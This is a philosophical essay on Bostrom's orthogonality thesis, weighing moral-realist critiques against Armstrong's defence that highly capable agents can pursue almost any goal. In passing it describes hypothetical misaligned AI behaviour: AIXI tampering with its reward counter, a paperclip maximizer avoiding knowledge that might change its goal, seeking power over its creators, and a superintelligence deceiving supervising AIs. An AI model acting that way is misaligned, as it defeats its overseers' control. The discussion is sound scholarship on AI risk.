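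Bostrom's definition of intelligence is more effective against moderate internalism. Michael Smith, for example, holds that moral judgments motivate people insofar as they are practically rational. On his view, someone who believes she has reason to help but isn't moved at all is irrational by her own standards. Bostrom could accept this. He would say that the unmoved machine is irrational but still superb at prediction and planning, just as he said of Parfit's hedonist. Smith's view allows this exception, so the definition answers the objection without any further theory of motivation, provided that the irrationality doesn't impair the machine's skill at finding means to its ends.

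A Platonist allows no exception for irrational agents. If she is right about motivation, Bostrom's remaining defense is that a machine might be superintelligent without ever fully comprehending the moral facts.

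## Whether means-end skill can exist without moral understanding

Bostrom's defense, which denies the comprehension premise, is only one sentence long. But it would be strange for a machine to surpass every human at physics and persuasion yet never grasp that killing people is wrong. Several critics have argued that nothing could be so good at finding means while understanding so little about morality.

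The critics' arguments would establish connections of different strengths between means-end skill and moral understanding. To rule out Bostrom's machine, a critic has to show that means-end skill requires moral understanding, as long multiplication requires addition. If the two merely tend to develop together, the machine is unlikely but still possible. Most people who can read music can also play an instrument, for example, but a person could learn the notation without ever touching one.

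### Whether a good planner needs true moral beliefs

Danaher objected in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* that means-end skill must include the ability to form accurate beliefs. A thief who is wrong about where the cameras are will probably get caught, even if she planned everything else carefully.

By 2014 Danaher was less sure, and in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* he explained why by analogy with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favors behavior that helps an organism survive, whatever beliefs produce that behavior. In one of Plantinga's examples, a man wants to pet a tiger but thinks the best way is to run away from it. He survives as well as someone who is afraid of tigers. Danaher suggested that some false beliefs might serve a superintelligence equally well.

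The tiger example only partly supports Bostrom. The man's mistakes cancel out when he meets a tiger in the forest, but they would make him fail if he had to design a zoo. A superintelligence has to succeed in situations nobody has met before, so it can't rely on errors that happen to cancel out and needs beliefs that are at least roughly true wherever its success depends on them. Danaher also noted that human designers would guide AI's early development and would presumably try to give it accurate beliefs.

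Bostrom can accept all this if the machine's success doesn't depend on moral truths. Suppose a paperclip maximizer is choosing where to build a factory. A site by the river would yield 1,000 paperclips in a dry year and none in a flood, and the chance of a flood is one half. A site on the hill would yield 600 either way. Without a forecast, the machine should choose the hill, since the river site yields only 500 on average. With a perfect forecast, it could build by the river in a dry year and on the hill otherwise, which averages 800, so the forecast is worth 200 paperclips.

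Now suppose the machine could instead find out whether building by the river would be wrong. If the answer has no bearing on floods or on what people will do, it doesn't change the yield of either site. The machine would choose the hill whatever it learned, so the answer is worth nothing to it.

This calculation assumes that learning the answer wouldn't change what the machine wants, and the realist denies this assumption. But if the answer might change its goal, the machine has a reason to avoid learning it. A 10% chance of giving up paperclips altogether would reduce the 600 it expects from the hill by 60. The machine wouldn't need to understand morality to suspect that such a change was possible, just as a person can refuse a drug she has never tried because she has heard it changes people.

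A commenter on Danaher's 2012 post gave another reason to expect gaps. Any finite reasoner will be better at some kinds of means-end problem than others. For example, a man might be very good at seducing women but bad at the much simpler problem of getting good grades in math. But gaps that come from limited ability should shrink as ability grows. The factory example gives a better reason to think that a gap in moral understanding could last, because more ability wouldn't make moral understanding any more useful to the machine.

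### Rationality as a single ability

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that means-end reasoning is part of a general rationality, so a machine that becomes much better at reasoning will become better at reasoning about everything, including morality. They say minds don't acquire beliefs one at a time according to how useful each one is. In their view, expecting the machine to improve only at finding means is as arbitrary as expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes.

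These critics point out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet humans can prove theorems about infinite sets and, if moral realism is true, discover that cruelty is wrong. They add that a machine would need calculus to take over the world. No instrument can detect a mathematical truth, and many realists think the same of moral truths. If a machine can discover mathematical truths anyway, it seems it should be able to discover moral ones too.

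The comparison with mathematics is probably the best part of this argument, but mathematical and moral mistakes are discovered in different ways. If a machine gets its calculus wrong, its bridges fall down and less steel reaches the factory. A mistake about infinite sets has no such practical effect, but it will often lead to a contradiction, which a careful reasoner can find. A moral mistake need not cause a practical failure or a contradiction. Someone who thinks that only paperclips matter could have consistent beliefs, and thinking harder might only make those beliefs more consistent.

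The critics would answer that reasoning does more than make our existing beliefs consistent. By reflecting on pain, a person can see that its badness doesn't depend on the day of the week, even if she could have denied this without contradicting herself. Perhaps people do have this ability, but it is unclear why a machine without it would be worse at forecasting floods or designing factories.

The comparison with black holes also shows how little the argument proves, since a machine that reasoned brilliantly about everything except black holes would be very surprising but not impossible. The argument is fairly plausible as a claim about what usually happens, and present-day language models can discuss moral questions about as coherently as they discuss anything else.

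### Deriving morality from agency

A critic wouldn't have to rely on insight if morality followed logically from something every agent already accepts. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that it does in *Reason and Morality* (1978).

He begins with the idea that anyone who acts regards her purpose as good, if only in the sense that she thinks it worth achieving. Even a burglar regards stealing the silver as good in this sense. Whatever her purpose, she will need freedom, which is control over her own behavior, and well-being, which includes life, health and whatever else successful action generally requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the rest of the argument from the agent's own point of view. Slightly shortened, it runs:

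1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. I have these rights simply because I am an agent, so all agents have them.

Gewirth calls the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone her actions affect, as well as her own. He thinks an agent who rejects it contradicts herself, because the rule follows from her own view of what she needs. The argument is about what every rational agent must accept, so even someone who rejects moral realism could use it against Bostrom.

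Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, uses Gewirth's argument against the orthogonality thesis. He compares morality with geometry. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals or methods, because the task is provably impossible. Kornai hopes that a proof of Gewirth's principle would constrain machines in the same way. He writes that if the argument could be shown to contain no errors, it would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for any machine able to understand it. He also notes that Bostrom accepts something close to Gewirth's starting point, since Bostrom expects nearly every intelligent agent to want to stay in existence and acquire resources.

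Much of the dispute about Gewirth concerns the move from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them. A chess player needs her queen and will do what she can to keep it, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty not to take it. A paperclip maximizer could see human interference the same way. Gewirth answers that an agent who claims no right must find it acceptable to be without freedom and well-being, which no agent can do. But the chess player doesn't find it acceptable to lose her queen either, and she still doesn't think its capture would wrong her.

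If the machine does claim a right, it might base the claim on its superior intelligence and conclude that it owes humans nothing. Gewirth would reply that the machine would need freedom and well-being even if it were less intelligent, so its claim really rests on its being an agent. This is a good reply if need justifies the claim, but a weaker one against a machine that thinks only superior minds have rights and would accept having none itself if it were stupid.

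Kornai wanted a computer to check Gewirth's argument, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, did this with a program called Isabelle. They found and fixed some minor problems. They had to combine several kinds of logic, including one for obligations and one for words like "I", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Gewirth's reasoning is supposed to work for anyone who goes through it, so they count a sentence as valid if it is true whoever says it, as "I exist" is.

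Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions they gave the program, but it can't show that every agent must accept those assumptions. Someone who finds the chess player's attitude coherent will still deny that needing something commits the player to claiming a right to it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they did not aim to defend Gewirth's theory against its rivals.

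A machine could violate Gewirth's principle even if the proof of it were sound, and it would merely be inconsistent. By contrast, no machine can square the circle, whether or not it accepts the proof that this is impossible. Kornai admits that "the pain so inflicted is relatively mild" and that agents live with contradictions all the time.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, treat this as an unsolved problem and name it after Hume. People can't hold their breath until they die, because a more primitive part of the brain takes over. Yet people volunteer for dangerous missions on principle, despite their instinct to avoid danger. Kornai and his co-authors don't claim to know how to make a machine's principles override its drives. They propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the machines can only prove theorems.

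Kornai quotes the philosopher Bond, who complained that Gewirth reduces moral evil to logical error. Kornai welcomes the description because he hopes to show that wickedness is a form of incompetence. But on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, it might not be. A paperclip maximizer could contradict itself about rights and still correctly predict how much ore a mine will yield. Bostrom has this kind of system in mind when he says that something can fail to meet normative standards and still be very powerful.

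The machine would also have to recognize humans as agents. Kornai worries that it might see us as people once saw goldfish, as creatures with a three-second memory and therefore no purposes worth respecting. Still, Kornai (2025) holds in *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* that a machine comes under Gewirth's principle once it declares that it can set its own goals. But a machine that cared only about paperclips might never declare this, and might not believe it.

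### Reasons for ends

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, starts from the requirement to take the means to one's ends, rather than from what an agent needs, as Gewirth does. In "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997), she argues that this requirement presupposes reasons for the ends themselves. Suppose a man feels an urge to throw his neighbor's mail into the canal. If he has no reason to do that, it is hard to see why he ought to look up the way to the canal. His urge may explain why he looks it up, but it doesn't show that failing to do so would be a mistake.

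If Korsgaard is right, nobody can coherently hold that reason requires only that we take the means to our ends. Bostrom doesn't hold that view, since he leaves open whether full rationality requires more.

Korsgaard's argument is about what an agent ought to do, while Bostrom's definition is about what it can do. A chess program finds strong moves without having a duty to win or a view on whether winning is worthwhile. The duty and the ability are easy to confuse because philosophers often use "instrumental rationality" for a norm that people can violate. Bostrom fairly clearly means an ability, since his explanation of the term mentions skill at prediction and planning.

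A follower of Korsgaard could reply that the chess program has no ends at all. By the same reasoning, a machine that saw no reason to make paperclips wouldn't be an agent, so it couldn't be an example of a highly intelligent agent with a worthless goal. Bostrom could stop calling the machine an agent if he had to, since that wouldn't make it any worse at taking steel from people who needed it. He was similarly willing to describe a mind without beliefs or desires.

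Critics of the 2012 paper don't seem to have used Korsgaard's essay, although it would have suited some of them. Danaher has a similar aim in his constructivism, which builds moral facts out of instrumental rationality, but his post on Bostrom doesn't mention her. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites a 1996 book by Korsgaard for the view that seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world is enough to make an agent ethical.

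Petersen considers this view highly controversial and mentions a counterexample from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. This Caligula is also a problem for the 1997 argument, at least when it is used against Bostrom. Even if an agent must see some reason for its ends, Caligula might think suffering is worth pursuing.

### Knowing what pain is like

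Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, would say that Caligula doesn't fully understand what suffering is. Pearce distinguishes the ability to represent a mind's formal properties from the ability to represent its subjective properties, or what its experiences are like. A sociopath with a high IQ knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care. Pearce thinks this indifference is partly a failure of understanding, which standard intelligence tests don't detect.

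Pearce's model of better understanding is mirror-touch synesthesia, a condition in which someone who sees another person get hurt may feel a similar pain. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have a far more powerful version of this, and would understand people's feelings better than they do themselves. He thinks it could not wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel their pain as its own.

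This argument has an advantage over those that rely on moral beliefs, because a Humean can doubt that believing pain is bad would motivate a machine. But pain is unpleasant in itself, so a machine that felt everyone's pain would presumably already want it to stop.

However, the machine could want to stop feeling people's pain without wanting to help them. It could avoid looking at them, kill them painlessly or dull its own sensitivity, as surgeons presumably learn to do. If it also wanted paperclips, its skill at planning would help it find the option that interfered least with production. Pearce himself thinks a benevolent superintelligence might not want creatures like us to exist, and might turn each person's matter into "a blissful smart angel".

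Pearce also concedes most of what Bostrom needs. He believes that digital computers have no experiences, and he accepts that someone could program one to convert the world into either happiness or misery, even though it wouldn't understand the difference. He denies only that this machine would be a *full-spectrum* superintelligence, which Bostrom never claimed it would be.

The comments on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a reprint of part of Pearce's essay, make much the same point. Gordon Worley objected that humans empathize because they use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, and that a superintelligence might work differently. Another commenter replied that an AI without experiences could take over the world. The commenter said it would lack only the ability to investigate the many kinds of conscious experience, which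 would hardly affect how many paperclips it made.

Pearce describes the ordinary human inability to feel things from other people's point of view as a cognitive deficit that evolution favored. If he is right, this ignorance helped our ancestors reproduce. A similar ignorance might help a paperclip maximizer, which would have no sympathy to distract it.

### Learned goals and evolved values

Petersen's own argument begins with how hard it is to define a paperclip. A designer who tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible has not said whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at once. Nobody could settle every such question in advance. Bostrom agrees, in his 2014 book, that designers couldn't write out a complex goal in full and that a machine would have to learn it. Petersen argues that learning a final goal requires reasoning about it,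 and that ethics can enter into that reasoning.

Petersen first has to explain how anyone could learn a final goal. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. Without one, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine can aim for coherence among all its goals and beliefs. For example, it might find that one part of its goal requires tiny paperclips and another part forbids them, and look for the most sensible way to reconcile the two. He considers coherence substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to count as a goal itself.

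Petersen then extends this reasoning to other agents. Just as the machine plans for its future versions and descendants to carry on its work, he thinks it will see itself as carrying on its designers' work, and will interpret its goal in light of theirs. They wanted paperclips that someone could use, which requires paper and living people. Even a designer who was a mad scientist seeking revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store, was carrying on other people's projects. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly ethical reasoning.

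It is doubtful that an agent would want what its makers wanted just because it knew what that was. Humans know that evolution shaped their desires by favoring those that led to more descendants, yet many use contraception. A paperclip maximizer might consult its designers' purposes to decide whether staples count as paperclips and still not care whether anyone was left to use the paperclips.

Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals that designers might be able to specify precisely, for example by giving the alloy, shape and size of the paperclip. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says we would still be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. This is a claim about what is likely, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

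By contrast, Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes the frame problem, which any intelligence separate from values would face: a realistic situation allows far too many possibilities to examine them all. A calculation by Kornai, made for another purpose, illustrates the scale. If he wanted to keep 500 of his 1,000 books, a computer comparing a billion possible selections every second would take more than 10^289 seconds to find the best one.

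Heylighen argues that living things cope with having many options because evolution has given them values that exclude most of them in advance. An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to work out whether the berry is poisonous. He concludes that an intelligence without such values would get lost searching through its options, and that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function.

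This is a good argument that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what is relevant, but that sense need not be moral. A con artist uses a keen sense of what matters in a conversation to take people's savings. A distaste for bitter berries is as useful to a vicious animal as to a gentle one. A paperclip maximizer could develop its own shortcuts by learning which kinds of plan tend to produce paperclips. Like humans pursuing their own goals, it would not have to calculate the exact value of every possible future.

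Heylighen has a better case with today's large language models, which learn from text that humans wrote. He argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them. Such models may well acquire the two together in most cases. But Heylighen also says that the real challenge is to make sure the models apply the ethical values they have learned, which implies that a model can learn those values and still fail to act on them.

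## Armstrong's argument that such agents can exist

None of these critics showed that means-end skill requires moral understanding. But their failure doesn't show that an agent can have the skill without the understanding. Bostrom argues for that possibility in a single sentence, claiming that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. Some readers think this claim is empty because, if "intelligence" just means skill at serving whatever goal one has, its independence from goals seems to follow from the definition.

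The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". A post on the online forum LessWrong, *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, replies that intelligent people have believed the opposite. It cites Yudkowsky, who once argued that we should create a superintelligence because it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it. The thesis can therefore correct a real mistake. But people can also overlook things that are true by definition, so the example does not fully answer the charge that the thesis is trivial.

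Bostrom's definition of intelligence implies that having a worthless goal doesn't in itself make an agent less intelligent. It doesn't imply that a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist, or that anyone could build one. Similarly, if we define a fast car as one that covers a lot of ground in an hour, running on orange juice doesn't in itself make a car slow, but it doesn't follow that a fast car could run on orange juice. The realist denies that a highly intelligent agent with a worthless goal could exist, so Bostrom needs an argument that it could.

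Yudkowsky now says he intends the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". He would consider it wrong if agents had a special difficulty preserving every goal except kindness. For example, an agent might easily work out how to make paperclips but struggle to make sure that it kept wanting them.

In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) worried that people defend a "true-but-useless" form of the thesis and then rely on a "useful-but-implausible" one. Supporters had told him that circular preferences don't count as goals, and he suspected that an agent that understood things like symmetry would face further restrictions on its goals. The thesis would be trivial if supporters could drop every goal that turned out to conflict with intelligence, so it matters which goals they exclude and why.

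### Efficiency and the restricted thesis

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to supply the missing argument. He posted a draft on LessWrong in 2012 and published the paper in *Analysis and Metaphysics* the next year. He grants that someone who rejects moral realism might find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defends it because the opposite view, which Kornai and others hold, is surprisingly common.

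Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better term than "intelligence", which has too many connotations. He keeps the usual word but treats the two as synonyms, since he judges an agent by what it achieves rather than how it works inside. His informal test for goals also looks at behavior, and says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals.

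Armstrong's restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The goal can be impossible to achieve. An agent could spend its life trying to prove that classical logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. His two exclusions concern whether an agent could function with the goal at all, and neither rules out the goal of making paperclips, so the restricted thesis still contradicts the realist's view. For agents that people could build, he says his arguments make the restricted thesis more likely but don't prove it, so he argues for the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little.

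Armstrong sets aside the literature on moral realism because, he says, philosophers can't currently settle that dispute by observation, while his own question, which motivations people could program into an AI, is mainly empirical. He also hopes that studying machines will show which kinds of agents can be influenced by moral arguments. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently.

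In the discussion of his draft, Armstrong gave a more tactical reason for writing about efficiency. He thought philosophers would get defensive if he attacked moral realism, and he hoped to avoid the issue. He wanted the realist to conclude that all rational beings will be moral, but that an AI might be efficient without being rational. A realist who thought this would have accepted Bostrom's thesis without giving up her realism. But if she believes that efficiency itself brings moral understanding, the change of vocabulary gives her no reason to stop believing it.

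### AIXI

Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory, whatever resources they would need. His main example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. As in Legg and Hutter's setup, the agent acts at each step and then receives an observation and a reward. It treats every program that might be producing these observations and rewards as a hypothesis about its environment. It gives shorter programs more weight and lowers the weight of programs that predict badly. Then it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses.

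Suppose AIXI can pull lever A or lever B, and only two hypotheses are left. Under a 10-bit program, A always gives a reward of 1 and B gives none. Under a 13-bit program, A gives none and B always gives 10. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shorter program has probability 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or about 0.9, for A and 1/9 × 10, or about 1.1, for B, so AIXI pulls B. If B gives no reward, AIXI discards the longer program and pulls A from then on.

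AIXI would calculate the same way whatever it was rewarded for. Armstrong points out that people could pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so they could reward AIXI for making paperclips or for curing malaria. He concludes that the thesis seems true "in the extreme theoretical case".

No computer could run AIXI. Armstrong mentions computable versions such as AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but they would still need enormous resources because there are about 10^30 programs that are exactly 100 bits long. Researchers still use this kind of ideal agent as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, describes "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

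Armstrong calls AIXI the best possible agent of its kind, which is too strong. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, AIXI's performance depends on the initial weights it gives its hypotheses, and with badly chosen weights it may never come to act optimally. This does little to weaken Armstrong's argument, which requires only an extremely capable agent.

A commenter on the draft found a more serious mistake. Armstrong had written that AIXI could maximize any utility function, and that this made the thesis "trivially true" for ideal agents. The commenter objected that AIXI can maximize only a signal it receives. If people rewarded it according to a paperclip counter, it would try to maximize the counter's reading, and it might do so by tampering with the counter instead of making paperclips. Armstrong thanked the commenter, and the published paper refers to reward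 signals and drops the word "trivially".

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) partly close this gap by replacing the reward with a utility function that assigns a value to each possible history of the agent's actions and observations. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever this function is continuous. But the agent's goals still concern what it does and observes, not paperclips it never detects.

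The correction matters to whether an ideal agent could have more or less *any* goal, but much less to the dispute with the realist, who says that no sufficiently intelligent agent could devote itself to an immoral goal. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and an agent that would do anything to anyone for a higher numerical reward seems to be a counterexample. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose.

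### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong next asks whether efficient agents with arbitrary goals could exist in our world. He imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the job of designing one. It would use its vast intelligence to design the most effective agent that real resources allow, and the result would be a real-world agent with the same goal. He then considers someone who denies this for some goal G, and says that she must accept all of the following:

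1. No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI.
4. A highly motivated and well-resourced human society could not achieve G itself.
5. The same is true of every possible alien society.
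6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an intelligence.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and says that the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature. But he also says that the later claims all derive from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. The realist already accepts the first claim, so she may not find the others any harder to believe. Similarly, someone who thinks perpetual motion is impossible will agree that the best engineers in the universe would fail to achieve it in a million years. The imaginary designer adds no evidence either, because it could succeed only if the agent it was trying to design were possible.

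The realist can also reject the fourth claim and keep the first. She agrees that people could cover the Earth in paperclips under threat of death, but they would want paperclips only as a means, like the people in Yudkowsky's story about the aliens. Armstrong treats the society as a single algorithm with goal G, which hides the difference between final and instrumental goals that Bostrom's thesis depends on.

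A commenter objected that the list sounds implausible only for a goal picked at random, while someone who denies the thesis needs it to hold for just one goal. This is a fair point against the thesis taken literally. But the "more or less" in the thesis allows for a few exceptions, so the realist needs the list to hold for very many goals, including every seriously immoral one.

The sixth claim is the easiest to compare with experience. Developers can already train systems to maximize many different rewards, although, as Dung notes, training can fail if the reward is too sparse. This can happen whether or not the goal is moral. A system rewarded only for curing every disease would have the same trouble as one rewarded only for making a trillion paperclips.

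### AIs that people could build

Armstrong then turns to AIs that people could build. He starts with human-level AI, which he defines as an AI that does any task at least as well as an average person, including composing ironic limericks. He assumes that if a person can have a goal, people could build a human-level AI with the same goal, if only by copying that person's brain into a computer. These goals could vary widely, since his list of human types includes religious saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants".

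Armstrong suggests several further ways to build such an agent. Engineers might take a charity worker's devotion to saving distant strangers and substitute paperclips for lives. Or they might combine two programs, one of which works to survive while the other threatens to delete it unless it makes progress toward G. The threatened program need not have G as a goal of its own, but the whole system would pursue it. Armstrong compares this to a person with a gun to his head, whose instrumental goals change while his intelligence stays the same.

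The realist can accept nearly all of this. Human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee good behavior, but her claim is about far more intelligent agents. Armstrong agrees that the thesis seems most vulnerable at the superhuman level, because whatever process produces a superintelligence might be unable to give it certain goals. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail there. "Incompleteness" means that there are large categories of goals no superintelligence could be given, and "convergence" means that every superintelligence people could design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness alone would refute the thesis, but he thinks his opponents usually have convergence in mind.

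Armstrong argues against convergence on the grounds that some designers would resist it. People with immoral goals would build an AI that didn't care about morality and would use every method they knew to keep its goals from drifting. For convergence to hold, they would have to fail even if they saw it coming. This makes convergence look unlikely, but a realist who thinks that understanding morality compels any agent will expect every such method to fail once the AI understands morality.

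Armstrong's argument about oracles is harder for the moral realist to answer. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone carried out a certain plan. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. The human-level AI would propose plans, ask the oracle how many paperclips each would yield, and carry out the best one. The combined system would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

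The realist might say that a superintelligent oracle would understand morality and refuse to help. This reply assumes that nobody could build an extremely good predictor that only answers questions, which is much harder to believe than that an intelligent agent would be moral. If she accepts that such a predictor is possible, perhaps because it isn't an agent and so has no motives, then the combined system can plan extremely well even though the part that chooses its actions doesn't take morality into account. She could insist that the system as a whole understands morality, but she would then have to explain how that understanding affects the part that chooses.

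Armstrong has other proposals, some of which he admits may seem weaker. A committee of human-level AIs might supervise the superintelligence and keep it working toward G, but this would fail if the superintelligence could trick them all. Or people might promise a benevolent AI a large reward for a day's work toward G, switch it off that evening and start a fresh copy the next morning. This would work only if the AI believed the promise and thought the reward justified the day's work. A realist would expect the AI to refuse if the work was seriously wrong.

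### "Superefficient algorithms"

Armstrong thinks convergence sounds plausible partly because of the words people use to describe it. "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable, he says, while "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He also cites another LessWrong user, Paul Crowley, who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

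The test helps a reader who finds convergence plausible only because "rational" suggests good sense about ends. Bostrom's thesis isn't about rationality in that sense, so replacing the word removes that confusion.

But Armstrong also replaces "follow the same morality" with "accomplish the same task", and this does change the claim. As a commenter pointed out, moral agents can have many different goals as long as they respect each other. One person can want to be an athlete and another a writer without either being immoral. A fairer rewording, that all superefficient algorithms would refuse to kill people for paperclips, may well be false but isn't ridiculous.

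The realist is talking about minds that can understand nearly everything, whereas the word "algorithm" suggests a program that can do only one thing, such as play chess. Armstrong himself holds that human beings are algorithms too, and a reader who remembers this may find it less absurd that sufficiently capable algorithms would agree about murder.

### Philosophical ability and unstable goals

Another commenter objected to the argument against convergence, suggesting that an AI might be unable to improve itself beyond a certain point without "philosophical ability", the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to state precisely. If this ability also led every agent to decide that a particular goal was right, then all sufficiently intelligent agents would share that goal. The commenter didn't claim to know that this was so, but thought it more probable than Armstrong did, who called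 it "very unlikely".

Armstrong replied that one could say the same of "mathematical ability", and asked why the philosophical version seemed any more plausible. The commenter answered that, among the minds we know about, those that can use philosophical reasoning to improve how they make decisions also seem to tend to use it to choose their goals. The commenter added that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that an ideal philosopher might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain was arbitrary.

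This is the sort of argument that Dung later said a critic would need, because it names an ability and is meant to link it to a goal, but the link is weak. Another participant pointed out that an agent has reason to avoid arbitrary beliefs, since they lead to bad predictions, but that getting rid of an arbitrary goal doesn't help the agent achieve that goal. Armstrong similarly said that philosophy has improved how people decide given their goals but hasn't shown them how to have better goals. A realist would dispute this, since she thinks people have made moral progress. Armstrong conceded that the argument provided some small evidence for convergence.

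Another suggestion was that efficient agents with bad goals can exist but are unstable, so any slight drift in their values carries them toward the right ones. Dangerous AI would then arise only through deliberate effort. This wouldn't contradict Armstrong's restricted thesis, which is about which agents are possible, not how they change, but it would make the thesis much less alarming. In the published paper, Armstrong adds that for convergence to happen, an agent with goal G would have to be unable to keep that goal while raising its own intelligence.

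Even if some goals are unstable, the stable ones might not be moral. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals stay stable in powerful AIs that reflect on themselves. These might be goals about the AI's own sensory data, and might not include kindness to humans. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, but that would be no reason to expect powerful AIs to be kind to us.

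One participant thought Armstrong had taken on an unnecessary burden of proof, because nobody knows which goals go with great intelligence, and anyone who expects a superintelligence to be good should have to explain why. This is a sensible reply to someone who wants to build one and hope for the best, but it supports only caution. It doesn't show that such agents are possible, which is what Bostrom and Armstrong claim.

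### What the realist can still deny

Another commenter urged Armstrong to write the strongest realist attack he could on his own paper. Armstrong said he couldn't, because although he had read the realists' work and debated them, their position made less sense to him the more he analyzed it. His paper therefore doesn't say which of the realist's premises his examples contradict.

A moral realist would naturally object that Hutter defined AIXI to maximize a reward supplied from outside, whatever it learns. To someone who thinks that learning moral facts changes an agent's goals, this definition seems to assume the point at issue.

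The complaint is only partly right. AIXI's definition is consistent and implies, without any assumption about morality, that AIXI would pursue reward better than any human could. If the realist's claim covers every possible mind, she has to say either that AIXI isn't intelligent, which is false on Bostrom's definition, or that it doesn't understand moral facts. The second answer is plausible because AIXI's hypotheses are only about its observations and rewards. It could predict everything people would say about right and wrong without having a view on who was correct. But then AIXI combines extraordinary means-end skill with a lack of moral understanding, and Bostrom's conditional reply depends on that combination being possible.

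The realist can still apply the objection to minds with limited resources. AIXI can consider every hypothesis, but a real agent has to use general concepts and shortcuts, and may need to think about its own workings to improve them. Perhaps it can't do this well without coming to understand morality. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues along these lines that imagining a clever paperclip maximizer is misleading. It asks instead whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would, as it developed, work out that some things aren't worth doing.

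Yudkowsky concedes that the simplest formulas for ideal agents don't cover agents that reflect on themselves, but he cites later work on agents that do, and that can modify themselves without losing their goals. As of early 2017, these designs still needed impossible amounts of computing time, but they could be given any goal. He says anyone who expects every AI to value all sapient life must therefore claim that researchers could make such designs efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips.

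That claim is coherent, and Armstrong's paper doesn't refute it. But the realist would have to explain why limits on time and memory make moral understanding necessary when an agent without those limits doesn't need it. Railton's suggestion that moral and nonmoral learning depend on each other might be the start of an explanation.

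## Whether the argument for AI risk uses two meanings of intelligence

The agents Armstrong describes only have to be very good at getting what they want. The argument that AI could destroy humanity also depends on them escaping human control. Bostrom describes such an agent differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

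Moral reasoning seems to be one of those domains. People argue about euthanasia and taxation, hospitals employ ethicists, and some answers are plainly better reasoned than others. A machine that surpassed us in physics and persuasion but reasoned about promises no better than a small child would hardly fit the definition. But if it reasons about morality far better than we do, one might expect it to see why it is wrong to kill people to make paperclips.

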